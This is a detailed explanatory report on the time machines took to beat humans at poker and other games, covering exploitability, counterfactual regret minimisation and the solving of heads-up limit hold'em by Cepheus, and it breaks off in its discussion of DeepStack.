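# Time to machine victory in poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

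## What counts as a declared challenge and a machine victory

Artificial intelligence researchers have used games as test problems since the field began. Chess was the best known until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy pose difficulties that chess and Go do not, such as hidden cards, play without turns, or rivals who bargain with one another. Researchers have claimed a machine victory of some kind in all four. This report examines how many years that took in each game and whether it took fewer than in chess.

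### Start dates and end dates

Each game has several possible start and end dates for measuring the time to machine victory. A game becomes a declared challenge when researchers publicly name it as a problem for AI to solve. That date is a better start than the game's invention, because nobody was trying to build a machine player when the game was invented.

But researchers often declare the same challenge more than once. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, 2017) presented a software environment for the game in August 2017 and described it as a new challenge for programs that learn. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between humans and machines, traces the proposal to use real-time strategy games, StarCraft's genre, back to 2003. The date of victory also depends on which result counts. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that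 a preliminary program challenged two top professionals in January 2019 and that a later version had since reached the game's top league. Depending on the dates chosen, the time to victory ranges from about seventeen months to about sixteen years.

Checkers, which has the longest written record, shows how far apart the possible end dates for a single game can be. According to the University of Alberta, its program Chinook lost a world championship match in 1992, became champion in 1994, was clearly stronger than any human by 1996, and led to a full solution of the game in April 2007. Even the 1994 title is ambiguous, because the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, had to withdraw from the rematch, as IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) notes. A historian could defend 1994, 1996 or 2007 as the year machines won at checkers, depending on the definition of winning.

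### The games side by side

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning that both players have seen everything that has happened so far. In games of imperfect information, such as poker, some of this is hidden. A poker player with two queens can't tell whether the opponent has two kings or a weak hand, and must choose one strategy to use against every hand the opponent might have.

The form of poker relevant here is Texas hold'em, in which players bet over up to four rounds on hands that combine private and shared cards. "Heads-up" means two players, "limit" means fixed bet sizes, and "no-limit" allows any bet up to the player's whole stack. In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies, directing hundreds of units. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven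 players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. A version without messages is called no-press.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a usual game at 80 moves in chess, 150 moves in Go and about 20,000 steps in Dota 2. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) counts thousands of actions in roughly ten minutes of play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that its program sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

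| Game | Players | Hidden information | Real-time play | Decisions per game | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | None | No | About 80 moves | None |
| Go | 2 | None | No | About 150 moves | None |
| Texas hold'em | 2 or 6 in the contests at issue | Opponents' private cards | No | A few per hand, over up to four betting rounds | None beyond the bets |
| StarCraft II | 2 | Enemy units out of sight of one's own | Yes | Thousands of actions | None needed |
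| Dota 2 | 10, in two teams | The map away from one's own team | Yes | About 20,000 steps | Among teammates |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Other players' private talks and coming orders | No; all move at once | One order per unit each turn, plus messages | Private, non-binding negotiation |

The decision counts use different units. A step in Dota 2 is a choice that OpenAI's program made every fourth video frame, and many of those choices matter far less than a chess move. The number of possible states is also a poor guide to difficulty. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, fewer than checkers, yet Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, judge it far harder for a computer to play or solve because the player to act can't tell so many of those states apart.

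### Unbeatable strategies and how programs learn

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess, Go, heads-up poker and one-on-one StarCraft II are examples, as is Dota 2 if each team counts as one player. Six-player poker and Diplomacy have more than two sides, so they do not qualify.

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner one dollar. A player who picks each move with probability one third will break even on average whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who always plays rock, for instance, paper wins a third of the rounds, scissors loses a third and rock ties the rest. If both players use this mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in a two-player zero-sum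 game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in expectation, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the favoured seat.

Now take a player who picks rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The opponent's best reply is to play paper every time, which earns on average

0.4 × (+1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1

dollars per round. Ten cents is this player's exploitability, the amount that a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its worst-case opponent. Over a thousand rounds it comes to about a hundred dollars. An opponent who kept to the equal mix would win nothing from the same player, so a long, even record against good opposition can conceal the leak completely. And the opponent who has switched to constant paper is now much more exploitable than the victim, because constant scissors would take a full dollar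 every round. In poker, researchers state exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game; the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

In imitation learning, a program trains to predict the moves that humans made in recorded games. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward, such as a win. It often gets this experience through self-play, in which it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself.

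Self-play can go in circles without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version learns only to beat the last one, rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. Vinyals and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to train against a mixture of all past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium. With enough computing power and a large enough model, self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this type, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, though the guarantee no longer holds once players must cooperate with humans.

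### Five kinds of victory

The end date can be set by any of five events, listed here from the largest claim to the smallest: solving the game, beating top professionals by a statistically significant margin, beating a champion in an exhibition, reaching a top percentile, and winning under restricted rules. The quality of the evidence does not always follow the same order.

Solving a two-player zero-sum game means computing a strategy that cannot lose in expectation. Bowling and colleagues distinguish three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position, a weak solution adds a strategy that guarantees this result, and a strong solution does the same from every legal position. Checkers has a weak solution, and the preprint *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports one for Othello. Neither chess nor Go has one, although programs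 play both better than any human.

Poker needs a further allowance because chance makes an exact solution hard to tell from a very close one. Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game "essentially" solved when a human lifetime of play could not reveal the remaining error. They define a lifetime as 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand of heads-up limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard error of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/game). At 95% confidence, even a perfect opponent could not reliably expose an exploitability below roughly 1 mbb/game.

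A solution guarantees a result against every opponent, including future ones, but not the largest winnings against weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) uses the term "ultra-strongly solved" for strategies that also improve the chances of profiting from a fallible opponent's mistakes. The guarantee disappears with three or more independent players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of players who each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each pick one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Six-player poker and Diplomacy therefore have no end date based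 on a solution, the strongest kind of end date.

A long match against top professionals supports a narrower claim, that the program was better on average than those people at that time. The match needs to be long to reduce the effect of luck. Bowling and colleagues calculated that 100,000 ordinary hands of limit hold'em still leave a margin of error of ±31 mbb/game, while a professional commonly hopes to win 50 mbb/game from a weaker player. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm used 120,000 hands against four specialists.

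A match win over people can precede a solution by years, because a match tests only the replies that those people chose, whereas a solution has to withstand every possible reply. Polaris, a limit-poker program, narrowly beat professionals in 2008. Bowling and colleagues put its exploitability at 235 mbb/game, although it lost only about 22 mbb/game to a nearly perfect strategy. A starker example comes from Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. "Superhuman" means stronger than the best humans under stated rules, and a superhuman program may still lose to some strategy.

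An exhibition against a champion usually lasts only a few games. If two sides are evenly matched and draws are impossible, a given side will win a best-of-three match 2–0 a quarter of the time, and will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. AlphaGo won 4–1, and Deep Blue won by one point, 3½–2½. Neither score alone would meet the usual standard of statistical significance, so anyone who holds poker to that standard while dating machine victory in chess to 1997 is being inconsistent. Backgammon shows the risk of relying on a short match. A program beat the world champion in 1979, but enthusiasts put the win down to luck, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*. More than a decade later, a much better-known program, TD-Gammon, was only approaching parity. Canaan and colleagues record that it lost a 40-game series to a former champion by a single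 point.

A percentile on a ladder, an online ranking that matches players of similar rating, reflects play against more varied opponents than an exhibition but supports a weaker claim. A program above 99.8% of ranked players still has 200 people at or above its level for every 100,000 on the ladder. "Human-level" suits such a result because it implies strength comparable to good human players, but not the ability to beat the best. When the program plays anonymously, opponents don't treat the game as a special occasion, but they also can't study the program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their blind ladder games do not directly measure how well the program would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

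Wins under restricted rules establish the least about the full game, and they tend to come first because engineers add complexity in stages. Canaan and colleagues report that a machine beat a leading Dota 2 player in a limited one-on-one version in 2017 and the world champion team in 2019. Even the 2019 match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The interface can also give a program an advantage. The program may receive the health of every visible unit at once, while a human has to click on each in turn, and it may act more precisely than a human can with a mouse. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair contest between a human and a machine is possible, which seems right, but some restrictions and advantages change the game much more than others, so each needs to be judged separately.

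Proofs also have conditions that limit what they establish. The 2007 proof that solved checkers covers the traditional starting position, but most tournament games now begin with three moves chosen at random. The reporter Kenneth Chang noted that the researchers had solved 21 of the 156 openings in use when the proof appeared.

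## Evidence from computation: heads-up limit poker solved

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and it was the first that researchers solved. In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced in the journal *Science* that their program, Cepheus, played so close to perfectly that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish it from a perfect player. Polaris, an earlier program from the same university, had narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beaten them in 2008.

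Before each hand, one player puts in the small blind and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then reveals three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each stage. Players can fold and give up the pot, call to match the current bet, or raise. Every bet or raise equals one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two, with at most four bets per round. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

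The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. A decision point, which game theorists call an information set, groups all the states that look the same to the player who must act. On the river, for instance, a single decision point covers all 990 two-card hands the opponent could hold.

### Hidden cards and tree search

A chess program searches a tree of possible moves, estimates how good the positions it reaches are, and works backwards to the best move. This is possible because the value of a chess position depends only on what can still happen from there. In poker, the value of a situation also depends on how the opponent would have acted with other cards.

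Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, makes the difficulty visible. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the first player may then bet one more chip or pass. Suppose that the first player always bets with the king and sometimes bluffs with the jack. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so if p is the chance that the bettor holds the jack, calling is better when

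2p − 2(1 − p) > −1, or p > 1/4.

The jack and the king were equally likely at the deal, so the chance of a jack exceeds a quarter only if the first player bluffs with a jack more than one time in three. Such a bluff gains on average only if the second player calls with the queen less than one time in three.

Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone when the first bluffs with exactly a third of jacks and the second calls with exactly a third of queens. A search that starts from "queen, facing a bet" and looks forward can't find these frequencies, because they depend on choices in other branches of the tree, so the solver has to find all the probabilities together. Heads-up limit hold'em has the same interdependence across hundreds of trillions of decision points.

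### From linear programs to regret

The oldest method for solving such games lists every complete plan that each player could follow and puts the plans into a table, with one player's as rows and the other's as columns. It then finds the equilibrium with a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the best value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, six for each player with two choices at each, so the table has 64 rows and 64 columns. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ plans, as Bowling and colleagues note.

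The sequence-form linear program avoids this explosion by assigning a probability to each sequence of a player's own actions rather than to each complete plan, so the calculation grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, but it became well known only in the 1990s, through the work of Koller and others. In 2003 researchers applied it to simplified versions of limit hold'em and built the first competitive poker program. Two years later Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial game with about 3.9 million decision points after they removed symmetries. The memory required still grows with the square of the number of decision points, so the full game was far too large to solve this way.

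The method that eventually solved heads-up limit poker relies on regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action taken, with the other player's choice unchanged. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for one dollar a round. A player who shows rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2.

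The rule called regret matching adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far. It then sets

probability of action a in the next round = R⁺(a) / sum of R⁺ over all actions,

where R(a) is the running total for action a, and R⁺(a) equals R(a) if that is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, the player chooses every action with equal probability. The first two rounds below follow Neller and Lanctot's example, and the third continues it. Each set of three numbers is for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

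| Round | Player shows | Opponent shows | New regrets | Running totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The equal mix after the third round is a coincidence of these particular moves, and another round would change it. The probabilities keep fluctuating from round to round, but if both players use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies over all rounds together approach a Nash equilibrium.

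Applied directly to poker, the rule would need a running total for every complete plan, and there are far too many plans. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that a separate set of totals at each decision point is enough. Its algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), calculates the regret at a decision point as if the player had tried to get there, and weights the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would have allowed it. The paper proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets calculated this way, so reducing the regret at every point separately reduces it for the whole game.

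CFR needs memory in proportion to the number of decision points, not its square. If both players' average regret is below some small amount ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average strategy. The upper bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

Even so, Zinkevich and colleagues couldn't run CFR on the full game in 2007. They sorted the possible cards in each round into ten groups of similar strength and treated the cards in each group as identical, which left about 57 million decision points. After two billion iterations on four processors, the resulting strategy was exploitable for only 2.2 mbb/game within the simplified game. No one could yet calculate its exploitability in real hold'em. Researchers later measured the University of Alberta's 2007 competition entry, which also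 came from CFR, and found it exploitable for 298 mbb/game in the full game. Most of that weakness probably came from the simplification, since the algorithm could solve the simplified game almost exactly.

### What CFR+ changed

By 2012, the largest game solved with CFR had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ decision points. Heads-up limit hold'em has several hundred times as many, 1.38 × 10¹³, even when hands that differ only in the names of the suits are counted as one. Oskari Tammelin, a co-author of the solution who had no university affiliation, devised CFR+, the variant of CFR used to solve it.

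Its most important change is to the running totals. Under ordinary regret matching, an action that has done badly builds up a large negative total, and it has to work off the whole deficit before the program uses it again. CFR+ resets every negative total to zero at once:

new total = the larger of zero and (old total + new regret).

Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors show the effect. A player first plays rock against scissors and wins, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, −2 and −1. In the next round the opponent switches to rock, the player plays scissors and loses, and the regrets are 1, 2 and 0. Ordinary regret matching now has totals of 1, 0 and −1, so it would play rock every time. If negative totals are instead reset to zero after each round, the totals are 1, 2 and 0, and the player would choose paper, which beats rock, two times in three.

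*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, describes three further changes in CFR+. Many versions of CFR sample only part of the tree in each iteration, while CFR+ goes through all of it. CFR+ also updates the two players alternately instead of simultaneously, and it gives later iterations more weight when it averages the strategies.

CFR+ is mathematically guaranteed to converge only at the same rate as CFR, so the guarantee does not explain why it converges so much faster. In a small coin-matching game, CFR took 3,539 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, and CFR+ took 343. The difference was larger in games that Tammelin and colleagues generated at random, with 1,000 choices per player. CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000. Their partial explanation is that CFR+ provably performs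 better when the best action keeps changing, as it does while both players are still learning.

The guarantee also covers only the weighted average of the strategies. In experiments, however, the latest strategy came close to equilibrium faster than the average did, so the researchers used the final strategy for Cepheus. They measured that strategy's exploitability directly, so their claim to have solved the game doesn't rely on the algorithm's convergence.

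### The Cepheus computation

Storage was as much of an obstacle as speed. CFR keeps regrets and strategy values for every decision point, which would have filled 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. The team rounded the values to whole numbers and placed similar hands next to each other, so that earlier values could predict later ones and the computer had to store only the prediction errors. This reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes. Full sweeps suited this storage scheme because the program could read a block from disk, update everything in it and write it back.

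The researchers divided the game after the second betting round into 110,565 parts, one for each combination of 63 betting sequences and 1,755 sets of shared cards. They ran the calculation on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. One computer handled the start of the game and the other 199 handled the parts. The run took 68.5 days and 1,579 iterations, which averaged 61 minutes each. This was equivalent to about 900 years of computation on a single core.

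The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. Calculating this required finding the best possible reply to Cepheus, which is much easier than finding an equilibrium because one player's strategy is fixed. Finding the best reply traditionally meant searching the entire game tree, which specialists long thought impossible for a game of this size, but a faster method appeared in 2011. Bowling and colleagues checked their implementation on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies in the full game. They also published the source code, and a website let visitors inspect the strategy. The claim therefore depends on the correctness of a calculation that others can examine, rather than on results against particular opponents.

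The same calculation showed that the dealer has an advantage. The dealer acts last in every round after the first and so sees more before deciding. Cepheus's strategy as dealer wins at least 87.7 mbb/game against any opponent, and its strategy in the other seat prevents any dealer from winning more than 89.7. The value of the dealer's seat under perfect play must therefore lie between these two numbers, at about nine big blinds per hundred hands, which is why players take turns as dealer.

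Some of Cepheus's strategy contradicts expert habits. Strong players had disagreed about whether the dealer should sometimes open by calling instead of raising, and Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. As dealer, many strong players make the last permitted raise in the first round with a wide range of hands, but Cepheus almost never does, even with a pair of aces. In the other seat, it plays more hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies might differ on these points.

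### The lifetime threshold

The threshold of about 1 mbb/game assumes an opponent who knows the perfect reply to Cepheus and plays it without error for a lifetime of some 61 million hands. The average result over so many hands is close to normally distributed, with a standard error of about 0.64 mbb/game, and such an average falls at least 1.64 standard errors below its expected value one time in twenty. The smallest edge that the opponent could demonstrate with 95% confidence is therefore about

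1.64 × 0.64 ≈ 1.05 mbb/game.

The team tuned Cepheus's compression so that the run would reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/game within the available storage, and the final result was just under that threshold.

A perfect opponent would still probably win. An edge of 0.986 mbb/game adds up to about 60,000 big blinds over a lifetime of play, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. The opponent would finish ahead about 94% of the time, but the typical lead would fall just short of the usual test of statistical significance. The threshold for "essentially solved" is a demanding convention, and it depends on a human pace of play. A computer could play ten lifetimes of hands, enough to detect an edge of about 0.33 mbb/game.

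### Exploitability and match results

Once researchers could calculate exploitability, they measured it for the programs that had dominated the previous decade. They also played each program against Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent. The table gives both results in mbb/game, as Bowling and colleagues report them. Hyperborean was the University of Alberta's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006.

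| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

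For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game. The worst-case opponent of the 2007 programs could have won more than a third of that, but a nearly perfect opponent won less than 4% of it. To measure such small losses, the researchers played a million pairs of hands per program. Both hands in a pair used the same cards, with the players' seats swapped to cancel some of the luck.

The 2009 program shows most clearly why match results can mislead. It lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, which suggested an improvement, but its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441 mbb/game. Its designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed much finer detail and helped in ordinary play but removed any guarantee against an opponent who looked for weaknesses. In 2012, by contrast, CFR-BR used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011 and cut exploitability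 by almost two thirds, but its loss to Cepheus did not measurably change.

This is because an equilibrium opponent wins money from only some kinds of mistake. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between choosing an action that perfect play would never use and choosing the right actions in the wrong proportions. The first mistake loses money even to an equilibrium strategy, but the second does not, just as always playing rock loses nothing on average to an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. Cepheus does not adapt to its opponents, so its matches could reveal only part of each program's weakness.

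The same limitation applies to the much newer language models that Provost and colleagues tested at heads-up no-limit. The best, GPT-5.3, lost about 160 mbb/game to a specialised poker program. Its choices were too predictable from its cards, so the researchers think an adaptive opponent could probably win a good deal more. They used a statistical correction for luck that needs only a tenth as many hands, but it can't reveal weaknesses that the opponent never exploits.

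People lost more to Cepheus than most of the older programs had. Visitors to its website played 3.56 million hands in about two years and lost an average of 170 mbb/game. Many were beginners or gave up early, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They used part of each player's record to rank the players and the rest to measure losses, to keep lucky streaks from distorting the results. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/game. Nobody verified who these players were, so the figure can't substitute for a match against professionals. The claim that Cepheus can lose by only a tiny margin doesn't depend on such a match, because the exploitability figure already covers every possible human opponent.

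### Limits of the solution

Bowling and colleagues describe heads-up limit poker as "essentially weakly solved". They include "essentially" because an error of 0.986 mbb/game remains. No one could claim more than a weak solution, because a strong solution has no clear meaning in poker, where the value of a later situation depends on the strategies that led to it.

Because Cepheus plays a fixed equilibrium strategy, it also wins less than it could from weak players. It does not try to detect when an opponent folds too often, for instance. A program that exploited such habits would become exploitable itself, and researchers were still working on this trade-off in 2026. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, presents a poker program that learns to exploit poor play instead of following an equilibrium strategy.

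The largest gap in this result is that it covers only one form of poker. In the version of heads-up no-limit hold'em that researchers commonly use, with 20,000 chips each and a big blind of 100, the free choice of bet sizes raises the number of decision points to about 10¹⁶¹. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could keep a running total for each point as the Cepheus cluster did.

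No-limit programs avoid the problem by considering only a selection of bet sizes or by calculating parts of their strategy during play. Both shortcuts make it harder to know how good the resulting strategy is. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) explains that a program trained on one selection of bet sizes can face unfamiliar situations when an opponent uses another.

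Heads-up no-limit apparently remained unsolved in October 2026. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, describe their program as superhuman but say only that it approximates an equilibrium. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 ± 41 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 50 mbb/game, so this is a very large margin. The company's researchers also say the program has "close to zero exploitability", but they give no measurement, and the history of the limit programs shows that exploitability can't be inferred from a winning margin.

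Exact figures for exploitability still come mainly from games small enough to search completely, such as Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. For no-limit hold'em, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* reports a match against Slumbot and a local best response test, which uses an opponent designed to find weaknesses. That opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one might win more. Solving a game requires an upper bound, which researchers could calculate for limit hold'em only after 2011.

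## Evidence from controlled matches: no-limit and six-player poker

Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of a no-limit program, so the evidence that machines have overtaken people at no-limit hold'em comes mainly from matches. Most of it comes from four programs. Claudico lost to professionals at heads-up play in 2015, DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals heads-up over the winter of 2016–17, and Pluribus beat them at a six-player table in 2019.

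### Luck and how to reduce it

A single hand of no-limit can cost a player the whole stack, so results vary far more than in limit poker. Burch, Schmid and colleagues measured this in *AIVAT* (2016) by having programs play each other with stacks of 100 big blinds. The result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, compared with about five in limit. For an edge of 50 mbb/game, or a twentieth of a big blind per hand, to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, a match would have to last

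(1.96 × 13 / 0.05)² ≈ 260,000 hands.

The professionals who later faced Pluribus played about 180 hands an hour across four simultaneous tables. At that pace, one person would need more than 1,400 hours.

Duplicate deals remove part of the luck by having the two sides swap cards and play again, as in the tests against Cepheus. Suppose a program holds aces against a person's kings and wins 20 big blinds, then loses only 15 when it has the kings. Its total of +5 reflects how the two sides played, since both had the same cards. A person would recognise the cards the second time, so organisers need two people to play the opposite seats separately, with their results added together. Duplicate deals can't correct for luck in the players' own choices, such as when a rare bluff happens to meet a strong hand.

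AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", corrects for some of that luck as well. It needs a rough estimate of what each situation is worth, and it adjusts the result of a hand for every random event whose probabilities are known:

adjusted result = actual result − (estimated value after the event − average estimated value before it).

Suppose a program is equally likely to get a good hand, estimated to be worth +3 big blinds, or a bad one, estimated at −1, so the average estimate is +1. If it wins 5 big blinds with the good hand, AIVAT subtracts 2 for the lucky deal, leaving +3. If it loses 1 with the bad hand, AIVAT adds 2 for the unlucky deal, leaving +1. The average result is 2 big blinds with or without the adjustment, but the gap between the two results falls from 6 big blinds to 2. The adjustments average to zero even when the estimates are wrong, so poor estimates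 leave more noise but do not bias the result.

AIVAT treats the program's own randomised choices in the same way, because the researchers know the exact probability of each. Opponents can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same whatever those cards were, so AIVAT can also average the outcome over all the hands the program might have held, giving more weight to those it was more likely to play that way. It can't adjust for people's choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

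In a million simulated hands, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, to about 4 big blinds. With that reduction, the 260,000-hand match would need only about 25,000 hands for the same statistical precision.

The main no-limit matches were as follows. A positive margin means that the program won.

| Program and date | Format | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb/game) | Statistical strength |
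|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Heads-up | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −91 | On the edge of significance |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | Heads-up | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 with AIVAT | Over 20 standard errors |
| Libratus, January 2017 | Heads-up | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 | 99.98% |
| Pluribus, 2019 | One program, five humans | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | +48 with AIVAT | p = 0.028 |
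| Pluribus, 2019 | Five copies, one human | 2 professionals in turn | 10,000 | +32 with AIVAT | p = 0.014 |

### Polaris, Claudico and the limits of abstraction

The earliest of these contests between programs and professionals were two limit poker matches played by Polaris, which narrowly lost in 2007 and narrowly won in 2008. In *DeepStack* (2017), Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues treat the 2008 win as the defeat of professionals at heads-up limit.

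No-limit poker was much harder than limit because the game is larger. Early programs simplified it by grouping similar hands, as Zinkevich and colleagues had done in limit poker, and by allowing only a few bet sizes, a method called abstraction. They computed a strategy for the smaller game before the match, then translated each real situation into the nearest one they had prepared for.

The translation causes errors because a program that has prepared only for bets of $100 and $200 has to treat a $150 bet as one or the other, and then works with the wrong pot size. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that abstraction reduced no-limit hold'em to about 10¹⁴ situations, and they think this loss of detail is probably why such programs played worse than human experts.

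Claudico, built at Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb/game in 2015. Poker players consider that a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The simulations above suggest that this is because results vary so much from hand to hand. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, 80,000 hands give a standard error of about 46 mbb/game, about half the margin.

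Local best response, the automated opponent that looks for weaknesses, was a more damaging test. It uses the program's strategy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, then picks the most profitable action from a short list, on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again. It won 4,675 mbb/game from the 2014 version of Hyperborean, 4,020 from the 2016 version of Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, another 2016 program. These winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, but each is more than four times the 750 mbb/game that a player loses by folding every hand.

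Human opponents had never won at anything like that rate, probably because they couldn't inspect the strategy and had too few hands to discover its weaknesses. Later programs needed a way to work out a better strategy during play.

### DeepStack's learned estimates

DeepStack came mainly from the University of Alberta, with collaborators in Prague. Each time it has to act, it solves the part of the game that lies ahead, which researchers call a subgame. It then takes one action and discards the rest of the solution, so it never stores a strategy for the whole game.

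Solving a poker subgame requires some record of how the players got there. DeepStack keeps two lists. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. If it always bets with aces and bets with a certain weak hand one time in three, a bet triples the probability of aces relative to that of the weak hand. The second list gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, the amount the opponent could expect to win from this point. The new solution must not let the opponent do better than these amounts. DeepStack therefore doesn't need to guess the opponent's range or round an unexpected bet to a familiar size.

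Solving to the end of the hand would take too long at the start of play, so DeepStack looks ahead only to a limited depth. At that depth, a neural network uses the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges to estimate the value of every hand that either player might hold. DeepStack needs all these values, where a chess program needs only one per position, because the value of a hand depends on what else each player might be holding.

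The researchers solved 10 million randomly generated situations after the fourth shared card and trained a network on them. They used that network to help solve a million situations after the third shared card, then trained a second network on those. By considering only a few bet sizes in each calculation, DeepStack could decide in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on the exploitability of this method. If the network's error is below ε and each calculation runs for T iterations, exploitability is less than

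k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Better estimates and longer calculations therefore bring the strategy closer to equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover the program that actually played, though, because considering only a few bet sizes breaks one of its conditions. Local best response found no weakness in that program and lost more than 350 mbb/game to it, but this is weaker evidence than a proof.

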